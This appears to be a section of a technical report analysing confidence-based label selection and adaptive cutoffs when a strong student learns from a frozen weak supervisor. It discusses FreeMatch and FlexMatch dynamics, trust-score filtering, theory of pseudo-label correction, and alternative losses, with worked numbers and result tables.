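FreeMatch's base cutoff is a running average of the teacher's confidence. For a frozen supervisor, the average confidence in each batch varies only by chance around a fixed mean $m$, so the update is, on average,

$$\tau_t = \lambda\,\tau_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,m$$

Subtracting $m$ from both sides gives $\tau_t - m = \lambda(\tau_{t-1} - m)$. Each step therefore multiplies the remaining gap by $\lambda$, and after $t$ steps the cutoff is

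$$\tau_t = m + \lambda^t(\tau_0 - m)$$

With two classes, the cutoff starts at 0.5. If the supervisor's mean confidence is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.999, the cutoff reaches about 0.69 after 1,000 steps and is almost exactly 0.80 after 5,000.

The class averages behave in the same way. If $v(c)$ is the average probability that the supervisor gives to class $c$, then

$$r_t(c) = v(c) + \lambda^t\left(\frac{1}{C} - v(c)\right)$$

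and the cutoff for the class settles at $m \cdot v(c)/\max_{c'} v(c')$. For a supervisor that gives "yes" an average probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45, the final cutoffs are 0.80 and 0.65.

The averaging constant $\lambda$ takes on a new role here. Wang and colleagues tried four values on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and found almost no difference in error, because $\lambda$ only controls how closely the cutoff follows a model that is itself changing. With fixed scores, $\lambda$ determines the whole path. Suppose a student has 10,000 labels and trains as Burns and colleagues do on language tasks, with two passes and a batch size of 32. It takes 625 steps, and the table shows where a two-class cutoff would end up if the supervisor's mean confidence were 0.8:

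| λ | CIFAR-10 error, model in training | Steps to close half the gap, frozen supervisor | Cutoff after 625 steps, frozen supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.94% | 7 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.92% | 69 | 0.80 |
| 0.999 | 4.90% | 693 | 0.64 |
| 0.9999 | 5.03% | 6,931 | 0.52 |

This setting hardly mattered in semi-supervised learning, but with a frozen supervisor it determines how much of the data the student sees. At 0.9, the cutoff is close to 0.80 within about 30 steps and removes many labels for the rest of training, while at 0.9999 it removes almost none.

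### Why the rise carries no information about the student

$\tau_t$ depends only on the supervisor's mean confidence, the starting value, the averaging constant and the number of steps, so the thresholds would be the same for a good student, a poor student and a network whose weights never change. In FreeMatch's original setting they would differ, because the average uses the confidence of the model being trained.

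This matters because a student does not always improve steadily. Burns and colleagues trained students on the data OpenAI uses for ChatGPT's reward models, which predict people's preferences between two answers. Students only slightly stronger than their supervisors usually kept improving throughout training. Much stronger students often improved at first, then got worse well before the end of the first pass through the data as they began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best point, which requires true labels to find, raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on this task and by 15 on the language tasks. FreeMatch's cutoff would have kept rising whether the student was getting better or worse.

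Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found the same pattern in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a mathematical analysis of a simple image network that learns from labels made by an even simpler one. When data are plentiful, the student first corrects some of the wrong labels, but further training can then make the student worse. The labelling model doesn't change, so its scores can't be used to tell the two phases apart.

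A cutoff based on the student's own confidence might also miss the decline, since a student can become more confident while copying mistakes. But the cutoff would at least depend on something that changes as the student trains.

### Classes that are hard for the supervisor

When one model is both teacher and student, FlexMatch lowers the cutoff for a hard class so that the model trains on more examples of it, even though the added labels are less reliable. With a frozen supervisor, a low learning status for a class is still evidence that its labels are unreliable, but it may not indicate whether the student would benefit from more training on that class.

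Suppose a small supervisor sorts customer reviews into praise, complaints and sarcasm, and classifies sarcasm poorly. It labels 250 reviews as sarcastic, but only 50 of them with a confidence above 0.95. A cutoff of 0.95 keeps those 50 labels, of which 48 (96%) are correct, while a low cutoff keeps all 250, of which 148 (59%) are correct. A large student pretrained on plenty of sarcastic text may need only the 50 confident examples to learn the class. If so, the low cutoff would add 100 wrong labels to a class the student could already learn without them.

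Theoretical work suggests that such differences are one reason weak-to-strong training succeeds. In the model studied in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher can learn an easy, specialised skill but not a hard one, while the student already has the hard skill from pretraining. The student improves by learning the easy skill from the teacher's labels, but training on them for too long can make it forget the hard one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, which would explain how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%.

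Experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor's difficulties predict the student's less well as the gap between the models grows. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though they trained on the same kind of labels and had more capacity to copy them.

Some classes will be hard for both models, for example because the texts are ambiguous. A lower cutoff may then give the student practice it needs, but many of the labels will be wrong and the frozen supervisor will never correct them. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) instead sets aside the questions on which the weak model is uncertain, trains the strong model on the rest, and then uses the strong model to label the ones set aside. This keeps the difficult questions but replaces the supervisor's labels with the strong model's.

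### Changing teachers, coupled teachers and schedules

A teacher can change during training for reasons unrelated to the student. This report calls a teacher "coupled" only if the student's progress affects it. A schedule moves the cutoff according to the step count or the date, without changing the teacher's scores.

Human labellers who improve with practice are a changing teacher. Suppose a company pays people to label legal documents, and over three months their accuracy rises from 70% to 85% and their confidence rises with it. FreeMatch's running average would rise because the labellers had improved, and it would rise just as much if the company had not yet started training a student. The labellers become coupled to the student only if its progress affects them, for example if they learn by studying its answers.

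Now suppose that the labellers do not improve, but the company lowers its cutoff on a monthly schedule. It accepts only labels with at least 90% confidence in January, 80% in February and 70% in March. The student's training set grows because the date has changed. With a frozen supervisor, FreeMatch's rule also applies a schedule to fixed scores, but its cutoff rises over time.

A changing teacher can help a student even when the changes don't depend on the student's progress. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, trained small students on a series of saved versions of a larger teacher, moving to the next version after a fixed number of steps regardless of how the student was doing. In one task, each input was a list of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct label depended on the product of six of them. The teacher learned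 the task abruptly, after about 10 million steps. A version saved in the middle of that jump helped the student reach 100% accuracy, while versions from the beginning and end of the jump did not. The middle version's predictions were correlated with each of the six numbers, which made those numbers easier for the student to find.

*Meta Pseudo Labels* couples the teacher to the student by measuring the student's loss on true labels after each student update and adjusting the teacher to reduce that loss. The paper tested this on 2,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, with true labels for only six. In a typical run, a student with a fixed teacher misclassified half of the points, while the student with the coupled teacher separated the crescents correctly. This coupling requires true labels, which the student in weak-to-strong training does not have.

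Even a coupled teacher's confidence may be a poor measure of the student's progress. *Meta Pseudo Labels* trains its teacher to produce labels that help the student, but that objective does not require the teacher's confidence to rise as the student improves.

A coupled teacher can also follow the student too slowly for the coupling to matter. With the averaging constant of 0.999 that Tarvainen and Valpola used for most of training, the student's starting weights would make up 54% of the averaged teacher after 625 steps. With a constant of 0.9999, they would make up 94%, and the teacher would be almost frozen for the whole run.

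### Is a schedule still a curriculum?

A schedule over fixed scores may still help, because it changes the order in which the student sees the data. FreeMatch's rule would start with all the labels and later drop the doubtful ones, while the company's calendar rule would start with the cleanest and add the others later. Both are curricula, and either might beat a fixed cutoff even though neither measures the student.

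Results from semi-supervised learning modestly support this idea. Wang and colleagues criticise two earlier methods, Dash and AdaMatch, for adjusting their thresholds in a way that is "disconnected from model's learning process". The criticism is less fair to AdaMatch, which scales its cutoff by the model's current confidence on labelled data. In their tests with 40 labels, Dash had a lower error than FixMatch on SVHN (2.19% against 3.81%) but a higher one on CIFAR-10 (8.93% against 7.47%). Averaged over all twelve settings, the errors were almost the same, at 15.56% for Dash and 15.67% for FixMatch. But Dash applied its schedule to a model that was still learning, so these results do not show how a schedule performs on fixed scores.

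It is hard to know which order to choose. The late decline that Burns and colleagues observed is a reason to use cleaner labels towards the end, when a student may start to copy the supervisor's mistakes. But the decline occurred mainly when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, so a schedule that suits one pair of models may discard useful labels for another. Experience with similar models can help in choosing a good schedule in advance, but the schedule cannot adjust if a particular student learns faster or slower than expected.

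In a short run, chance may also have more influence than the intended order. In the 625-step case with a $\lambda$ of 0.999, the cutoff passes 0.55 after about 182 steps. An example with a confidence of 0.55 counts if the random shuffle puts it before that point and is ignored otherwise. Testing whether the order itself helps would require comparing the schedule with a fixed cutoff that keeps the same number of equally good labels. Otherwise, any gain could come from the choice of labels rather than their order.

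### Saturated confidence

A teacher's confidence can stop being informative even if the teacher is still learning. A saturated teacher's confidences are nearly all close to 1, so they barely differ between examples and have little room to rise.

If almost every prediction has a confidence above 0.95, FlexMatch's count for a class is roughly the number of examples the teacher assigns to it, so the status measures how common the class is. If all classes are equally common, every cutoff will be close to 0.95 and FlexMatch will behave like FixMatch. Otherwise, only the most common class will keep the full cutoff.

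The DINOv2 teacher that Tarubinga tested in CW-BASS v2 (August 2026) was saturated on Pascal VOC, with 98% of its confidences at or above 0.95. The original CW-BASS cutoff, which let through nearly every pixel, was

$$\tau = \frac{0.6}{1+e^{-0.5(\bar c - 0.5)}}$$

where $\bar c$ is the teacher's mean confidence, with a lower limit of 0.3. Even at a mean confidence of 1, this gives only 0.34, so the cutoff would be nearly constant for any teacher. The harm came from what the low cutoff let in. Few pixels had a confidence between 0.33 and 0.95, but many of the teacher's mistakes were among them. The adaptive cutoff admitted 99.9% of all the mistakes, compared with 63% for a fixed cutoff of 0.95.

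Other constants did not solve the problem. Tarubinga tried several, and none came within 2.7 points of the fixed cutoff's best score. CW-BASS v2 adds a floor, a minimum cutoff that rises with the teacher's mean confidence. It went from 0.58 to 0.92 during training, much as an adaptive rule is supposed to do, but still let through about 91% of the pixels. The table gives the scores in mIoU, which measures the average overlap between predicted and true regions:

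| Cutoff rule | Pascal VOC, first run | Pascal VOC, mean of three runs | ADE20K, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 87.40 | 86.19 | 49.10 |
| Original adaptive cutoff | 84.07 | 84.35 | 49.67 |
| Adaptive cutoff with floor | 82.32 | 81.88 | 50.58 |
| FreeMatch's rule | 79.10 | 79.36 | not tested |

FreeMatch's rule, which Tarubinga implemented from its published definition, also scored poorly, so the problem is not limited to the CW-BASS formula. It may have scored low because a very common class, such as background, pushes down the cutoffs for all the others. In a separate comparison, lowering cutoffs for difficult classes did not help either, averaging 58.6 on the six hardest classes against 59.2 for a single adaptive cutoff.

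The table's comparison with the fixed cutoff does not isolate the effect of the cutoff, because the fixed cutoff was used with a different loss and a different way of distorting images. Tarubinga estimates that the differences measured so far explain about 1.2 points of the gap. The fixed cutoff's score also varied between runs, and in one of the three it was only 84.09, slightly below the original adaptive cutoff's score in the same run. With three runs each, the fixed cutoff's lead was statistically significant only over the floor and FreeMatch's rule.

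On ADE20K the order was reversed, and the floor did best. The teacher was saturated there too, with confidence at or above 0.95 on 85% of pixels, but its confident predictions were right only about 89% of the time, compared with 98.5% on Pascal VOC. Tarubinga suggests that a fixed cutoff then accepts too many wrong labels at full weight, whereas the CW-BASS loss gives less weight to less confident ones. If so, the loss may explain more of the advantage than the moving cutoff does. The advantage was only 1.5 points in a single run, and the fixed cutoff's score varied by more than 3 points between runs on Pascal VOC.

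This is one author's study of image segmentation, and its averaged teacher changes during training, so the results do not show how a frozen supervisor would behave. They do suggest that adaptive cutoffs can fail even when the teacher updates with the student. Saturated confidence would also mean something different in a weak supervisor. The Pascal VOC teacher was nearly always confident because it was nearly always right, but a supervisor with 65% accuracy and 98% of its confidences above 0.95 would be badly overconfident.

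### Measuring progress on training data

True labels can show whether a teacher's confidence is justified only if the teacher has not trained on them. CW-BASS v2 uses a fixed cutoff if at least 95% of the confident predictions are correct, and the floor otherwise. On ADE20K, Tarubinga found that 98.4% of confident predictions were correct on training images but only 89.3% on held-out ones, so the two sets of images lead to opposite choices. Such gaps tend to grow during training. As a model memorises its training labels, its measured mistakes on them approach zero, so a rule that relaxes the cutoff as mistakes become rarer will do so even if the model has not improved on new data.

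Holding out enough labels can be difficult. CW-BASS v2 reserves 5% of its labelled images, or about nine images on Pascal VOC, which is too few to distinguish 98% from 89% reliably. Tarubinga therefore checked the 95% rule afterwards, using 200 validation images per dataset and fully trained teachers. The rule picked the better of the two options for all six teachers, but this did not show how well it would work during training.

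The supervisor in weak-to-strong training avoids this bias because it labels only examples it has not trained on. When Burns and colleagues split the data, they keep examples that share a question or passage in the same half, so that the supervisor does not label examples closely related to those it has already seen.

Measuring the student's progress is harder, because all its labels come from the supervisor. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues use the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training. Choosing the stopping point with true labels would have raised the performance gap recovered by about 10 percentage points. Holding out examples prevents the student from scoring well just by memorising their labels, but the supervisor makes the same kinds of mistakes on the held-out examples, so a student that learns to imitate those mistakes will appear to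 be improving.

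## What a frozen supervisor's confidence is still good for

A frozen supervisor's confidence cannot track the student, but it can still help to choose the training data. Some of the supervisor's labels are more likely to be right than others, and its confidence may show which. Static selection ranks all the labels once, before the student starts training, and never revises the ranking. If $s(x)$ is the score of the label for example $x$, the student trains only on

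$$\{x : s(x) \ge \theta\}$$

where $\theta$ is either a value fixed in advance or the value that lets a chosen share of the labels pass, such as the top 20%.

### When a ranking picks out good labels

Calibration matters most for a cutoff fixed in advance, because an overconfident supervisor gets more of the kept labels wrong than the cutoff suggests. Keeping the 20% of labels with the highest confidence depends only on their order, which can still be right when all the confidences are too high.

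The scores also have to differ between examples. Suppose two supervisors are each right on 70% of examples. One gives every label a confidence of 0.7, while the other gives half of its labels 0.9 and the other half 0.5. Both are perfectly calibrated. A threshold can't separate the first supervisor's correct labels from its wrong ones, but keeping only the second's 0.9 labels gives a set that is 90% correct. Saturated confidence, where nearly every score is close to 1, is as unhelpful as the constant 0.7.

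Even widely spread scores can mislead if the supervisor makes some of its mistakes with high confidence. Suppose 250 of its 1,000 labels are wrong, of which 150 are scattered, low-confidence mistakes and 100 are sarcastic reviews that it confidently classifies as praise. Keeping the 400 most confident labels could remove all the scattered mistakes and none of the sarcastic reviews. A quarter of the remaining labels would still be wrong, and the mistakes would now all follow one pattern, which a student can easily learn. A researcher could detect this by comparing the remaining labels with true labels, but not from the scores alone.

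### Burns and colleagues' early test

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried static selection, one of several ideas they tested without careful tuning. They trained the student only on the supervisor's most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. This helped when the labels were very poor, at about 60% accuracy, but stopped helping at about 70% to 80%. The pattern was the same for language tasks and chess puzzles. Poor calibration is unlikely to explain why the method stopped helping, because they found the labels were generally well calibrated.

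Purity does not explain the pattern either. Suppose a calibrated supervisor's confidences on a two-class task are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, so its accuracy is 60%. The top 20% of its labels, with confidences from 0.66 to 0.70, are 68% correct, a gain of 8 points. If the confidences instead run from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy is 75% and the top 20% of labels are 95% correct, a gain of 20 points. Selection raises purity more for the better supervisor, yet selection stopped helping when supervisors were better.

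Selection must therefore have hurt the student more than the cleaner labels helped. It removes at least 80% of the student's training examples. The examples a supervisor labels confidently also tend to be easy, so a strong student may have little to learn from them.

Burns and colleagues studied the effect of easy examples separately, using true labels. For several language tasks, they rated each example by how large a model had to be to classify it reliably. They then trained students on sets of equal size with different limits on difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as they admitted harder examples, although small models got worse once the examples became too hard for them to fit. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but did no better on hard puzzles than before training.

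These results suggest that confident labels likely failed in part because their examples were easy, but confidence is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Burns and colleagues compared confidence with difficulty ratings from humans and GPT-4. The three agreed better on reasoning tasks such as mathematics than on some language tasks, so the explanation is more convincing for reasoning. A direct test would compare the selected labels with random labels for equally difficult examples.

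### Predicting which labels are correct

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran such a test in *Trust Functions*, their study of better scores for static selection. They trained a small separate network to predict whether the supervisor's answer is correct. The network takes as input the supervisor's hidden state, the numbers in its last layer as it produces the final token (piece of text) of its answer. These numbers may contain signs of a mistake that do not appear in the supervisor's output probabilities.

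The method has four steps:

1. The supervisor answers questions from a source dataset with true labels, which show whether each answer is correct.
2. The small network learns to predict correctness from the hidden states.
3. The supervisor labels a target dataset without true labels, and the network gives each label a trust score between 0 and 1.
4. The student trains on the labels with the highest trust scores.

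How well the network separates correct labels from incorrect ones depends on where it reads the hidden state. On chess puzzles, it ranked a random correct label above a random incorrect one 96% of the time when it read the hidden state at the last token of the supervisor's answer, but only 74% of the time at the last token of the question. Random scores would do so 50% of the time.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared trust scores with random choice and with the supervisor's own confidence, keeping the same number of labels each time. They also trained students on the same number of true labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters:

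| Task | Supervisor → student | No training | Random | Confidence | Trust | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Knowledge questions | OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Gemma3-1B → Llama3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
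| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 27.0 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The value of the supervisor's confidence varied widely between tasks. On knowledge questions, choosing labels by confidence gave results within 0.4 points of random choice across eight pairs of models. On chess, it beat random choice in seven of eight pairs, and with the 4B student it did better than both trust scores and true labels. But when Gemma supervised Llama on mathematics, training on the confident labels made the student less accurate.

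Trust scores were more reliable, beating confidence in all eight pairs on knowledge questions and in seven of eight on chess. They also matched or beat true labels in six of the knowledge pairs and five of the chess pairs, according to the paper's significance tests. Those tests account for chance in the test questions but not for variation between training runs.

The advantage of trust scores over confidence may come partly from how the comparison measured confidence. When the supervisor saw five worked examples before each question, selecting by its confidence gave 86.5% for the Qwen3-14B student and 77.9% for OLMo2-13B, which closed about half the gap to trust scores for both students.

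The knowledge results also call for caution because the source and target data may overlap. The source was MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The roughly 100,000 training questions distributed with it include some from ARC and OpenBookQA, which supplied three of the five target datasets. The network may therefore have trained on some of the questions it later scored. It ranked the labels from Qwen3-0.6B almost perfectly on those three datasets, but it ranked a correct label above an incorrect one only 85% of the time on SciQ and 76% on SocialIQA.

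For the Qwen3-14B student, the pattern is the same on SciQ and SocialIQA alone, with averages of about 83.5% for random choice, 83.2% for confidence, 84.9% for trust and 84.8% for true labels. But for OLMo2-13B, most of the gain came from OpenBookQA, where accuracy was 54.2% with random labels and 78.8% with trusted ones. Chess does not have this problem because the source and target puzzles did not overlap.

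### Easy puzzles and correct labels

Trust scores also favour easy examples. Every chess puzzle in the study had a difficulty rating, and the trusted puzzles were easier than average. To find out whether this explained the gains, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on random puzzles with the same mix of ratings. In another test, they kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the correct ones from the database. The table gives the results for students supervised by Qwen3-0.6B:

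| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, supervisor's moves | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random puzzles matched for difficulty, supervisor's moves | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Trusted puzzles, supervisor's moves | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Trusted puzzles, true moves | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Same number of puzzles without trust selection, true moves | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

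Easier puzzles helped the two smaller students but not the two larger ones, and the 14B student lost 2.2 points. This fits the explanation for Burns and colleagues' result, in which easy examples make training less effective and cleaner labels have to make up for it. Here the labels were clean enough to do so, with about 95% of the trusted ones correct, although the supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. The comparison is not exact, because a supervisor is usually right more often on easy puzzles, so matching the difficulty may also have made the random labels slightly cleaner.

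The true moves differed from the supervisor's on only 4.7% of the trusted puzzles, and training on the true moves instead made the students slightly worse. Some of the supervisor's apparent mistakes were good moves that a chess engine rated above the database's answer. The choice of puzzles mattered more. When trained on true moves, the 14B student reached 43.6% with the trusted puzzles and 39.9% with puzzles chosen without trust selection. A student that outperforms one trained on true labels may therefore owe much of its advantage to better examples.

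### Setting the cutoff with held-out labels

These comparisons do not show how many labels to keep in practice. For the knowledge questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the target's true labels to count how many answers the supervisor had got right, then kept that many labels, up to 2,000. A user without true labels could not do this. They therefore also propose choosing the cutoff from a smaller labelled sample of the target data:

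$$U(\theta) = \hat r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(\theta)}}$$

Here $n(\theta)$ is the number of labels in the sample that pass the cutoff, and $\hat r(\theta)$ is the share of them that are wrong. The second term is a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If the cutoff is fixed in advance, the true share of wrong labels is at most $U(\theta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The rule picks the lowest cutoff for which $U(\theta)$ is within a chosen limit.

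In the chess test, the sample had 3,000 puzzles, and both the error limit and $\delta$ were 10%. The rule gave a cutoff of 0.895, which kept 16.1% of the labels in a separate pool, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. About 474 puzzles in the sample passed the cutoff. With that many puzzles, the safety margin is 4.9 percentage points, so the rule could accept the cutoff only if at most 5.1% of their labels were wrong.

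But the guarantee does not strictly apply, because the rule compares many cutoffs and picks one that looks good on the sample. Correcting for 3,000 comparisons replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/3000$, which raises the margin for 474 puzzles to 10.4 points. That margin alone exceeds the limit, even if every label in the sample is correct. With the correction, no cutoff met the limit. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest comparing only about 100 cutoffs, or choosing the cutoff on one part of the sample and checking it on the other.

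The formula does not depend on where the scores come from, so it would work equally well for the supervisor's own confidence. If no confidence cutoff meets the limit, either the confident labels contain too many mistakes or the sample is too small to tell whether they do.

### Labelled source data

The main drawback of a trust score is that training the network requires labelled source data. On chess, a network trained on 100 labelled puzzles ranked a correct label above an incorrect one 76% of the time. This rose to 84% with 1,000 puzzles, 89% with 10,000 and 96% with 50,000.

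The source also has to resemble the target. A network trained on chess ranked answers to knowledge questions correctly only 56% of the time, little better than chance. Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that true labels are often plentiful for well-studied tasks even when scarce for the target. In one test, the network learned from ordinary mathematics problems, then scored answers to harder ones. The supervisor's confidence needs no labelled source data, so it may be the only score available for an unfamiliar kind of task.

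Each trust network takes the hidden states of one supervisor as input, so a new supervisor requires a new network. This applies when Uzunoğlu and colleagues use each trained student to supervise the next.

### Why a student can correct labels that never change

Static selection leaves some wrong labels in the training data and leaves many examples out, yet the student can still do well on both. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, give one explanation for the wrong labels. They analyse a new model that trains on labels from an earlier one, so the labels need not improve during training. Their argument uses the idea of neighbours, which are examples that become nearly identical after small changes, such as slightly different crops of the same photograph. It rests on three assumptions:

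- Any small group of examples in a class has a larger group of neighbours in the same class. The theory calls this expansion.
- Few neighbours belong to different classes.
- The student gives neighbouring examples the same answer.

Suppose 10% of the examples in a class have wrong labels, and the neighbourhood of any group that size is at least three times as large as the group. The neighbourhood of the mislabelled examples then covers at least 30% of the class, so at least 20% of the class is correctly labelled neighbours. A student that gives neighbours the same answer cannot fit the wrong labels without contradicting many correct ones, so it fits the labels best overall by predicting against the wrong ones.

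Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend the argument to supervisors that label only some examples, as happens with static selection. They call the student's overruling of wrong labels "pseudo-label correction" and its good performance on unlabelled examples "coverage expansion". They also relax the third assumption, so that the student only has to give most examples the same label as most of their neighbours.

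One experiment used film reviews and a very crude supervisor. The supervisor labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. This rule wrongly labels the review "It's horrible that this wonderful film won no awards" as negative. A paraphrase that begins "It's incredible that" gets the correct label, and one that begins "It's a shame that" gets no label. A student that treats the three sentences alike can learn from the correct label, correct the wrong one and classify the unlabelled sentence.

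A student that only counted words could instead learn the rule itself. It would reproduce every label, including any wrong ones, and have no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. The outcome therefore depends on how the student represents the text as well as on the labels.

For examples of one true class, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan prove that, under certain conditions,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

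Here $\alpha$ is the share of labels that are wrong, and disagreement is the share of labels that the student contradicts. The constant $c$ measures how strongly the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones, and $\rho$ is the share of examples with a neighbour to which the student gives a different answer. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, the student contradicts 15% of all labels, and $\rho$ is zero. If $c$ is 0.8, the student's true error is at most 11%, so the student must be more accurate than its labels. If $c$ is 0.3, the upper bound is 26%, so the student is not guaranteed to be more accurate than its labels.

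In the film-review experiment, the student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model's representation of the text. Among reviews that contained either word, 11% of the labels for negative reviews were wrong, but the student's error was only 4%. For positive reviews, 33% of the labels were wrong and the student's error was 35%, so there was no correction. The measured value of $c$ was higher for the negative reviews, and a tighter version of the bound predicted correction only for those. On reviews with neither word, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. These figures are the worst of five runs.

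*Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* holds that successful self-training requires the supervisor to grow more confident about the remaining data. A frozen supervisor cannot do this, but the student may still learn those examples through their labelled neighbours, which is called coverage expansion. A strict confidence cutoff could prevent that by removing every hard example of a certain kind. Confident mistakes are also a problem if they cluster. For example, if the supervisor has mislabelled two sarcastic reviews, neither is of much help in correcting the other.

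The theory suggests that rewarding consistent answers should help, but the evidence is weak. Burns and colleagues had the student reword its training examples and added a loss that encouraged the same prediction for both versions. This brought no improvement on the language tasks they tried. Perhaps pretrained students are already consistent enough, or the reworded examples were too similar to the originals to connect wrongly labeled examples with correctly labeled ones.

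### Changing the loss for doubtful labels

A cutoff discards whatever information a doubtful label contains. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, keep every label but use a different loss for the doubtful ones. Before training, they choose a confidence threshold so that a fixed share of the labels, between 5% and 30%, falls below it. Labels above the threshold use ordinary cross-entropy. The others use reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of $y$ and the student gives it $p$, the two losses are

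$$\text{CE} = -y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

$$\text{RCE} = -p\ln y-(1-p)\ln(1-y)$$

If $y$ is 0.55, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when $p$ is also 0.55, so the student learns to be unsure. Reverse cross-entropy is linear in $p$, with a slope of about −0.20. It is lowest when $p$ is 1, so it always pushes the student gently towards a definite "yes". For a label of 0.95, the slope is −2.94 and the push is about 15 times as strong. The supervisor's confidence therefore affects how strongly the student learns from a label, but the student doesn't have to copy its uncertainty.

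Xu and colleagues tested this property by moving all the labels closer to 0.5 without changing which class each one favoured. In the most extreme case, a label of 0.9 became 0.5004. Students trained with ordinary cross-entropy became much less accurate, while those trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate. Reverse cross-entropy works here only if the supervisor's low-confidence labels are still right more than half the time.

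On two datasets that record which of two chatbot replies is more helpful or less harmful, the switching loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy for all 12 combinations of dataset and models. The largest gain was from 66.03% to 69.20%, when Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B on the HH-RLHF dataset, but ten of the 12 gains were below one percentage point. Each result for the switching loss was also the best from four thresholds, which gave it an advantage over ordinary cross-entropy.

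The threshold may not be necessary. Xu and colleagues also tried a loss that adds the ordinary and reverse terms for every label, whatever its confidence. It beat the switching loss in five of six comparisons on HH-RLHF but lost all six on the other dataset, CAI-Harmless. The results are clearer evidence for combining the two losses than for switching between them at a particular confidence.

### A supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student

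Confidence and trust scores both estimate whether a label is correct, but they do not show whether the student would copy a mistake. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that this second question determines how useful a supervisor is. They prove it for squared error and linear students, such as a linear layer trained on top of a frozen model. In the simplest case, the student copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest:

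$$\text{supervisor's error} = E_{\text{copied}} + E_{\text{filtered}}$$

$$\text{student's error} = A + E_{\text{copied}}$$

Here $A$ is the error the student would have if it trained on true labels. The student does better than its supervisor only if $E_{\text{filtered}}$ is larger than $A$.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These figures would arise if $A$ were 2 and the supervisor's error had two parts, of 4 and 1. A student that filters out the larger part would have an error of 2 + 1 = 3, and one that filters out the smaller part would have 2 + 4 = 6.

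Burns and colleagues found a similar effect in classification. They trained students on two sets of SciQ labels with the same accuracy. One set came from a supervisor that used only some of the student's input features. The student could easily reproduce this supervisor's mistakes, and its accuracy was little better than the supervisor's. In the other set, the mistakes were random, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. A filter that removes likely mistakes is therefore most useful when the student would otherwise copy them. If the mistakes are random, the student may learn the right answers despite them, and the filter mainly shrinks the training set.

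Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data cannot always reveal a supervisor's value. In another example, two different sets of true values are compatible with the same predictions from the supervisors and students. The first supervisor's student has an error 3 lower than the supervisor's under one set and 1 higher under the other. No calculation based only on those predictions, including agreement between supervisors, can distinguish the two cases. In classification, confidence also comes from the supervisor's predictions, so it probably has the same limitation.

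A limited number of true labels can be enough to decide which supervisors to use and how much weight to give each. In the linear theory, the number required depends on how many differences between the supervisors' students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. The proofs do not cover students that update all their weights, which most students in the weak-to-strong experiments do.

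## The auxiliary confidence loss: a threshold on the student's own predictions

Static selection and the switching loss use only the supervisor's labels. The auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced, also uses the student's predictions. It keeps every weak label but mixes each one with the student's current prediction, so the student can move away from a label that contradicts what it has already learned. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

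The confidence loss uses a decision threshold that adapts during training, only to choose which class to round a prediction to. FlexMatch and FreeMatch also adapt a threshold, but they use it as a cutoff to decide whether to train on an example at all.

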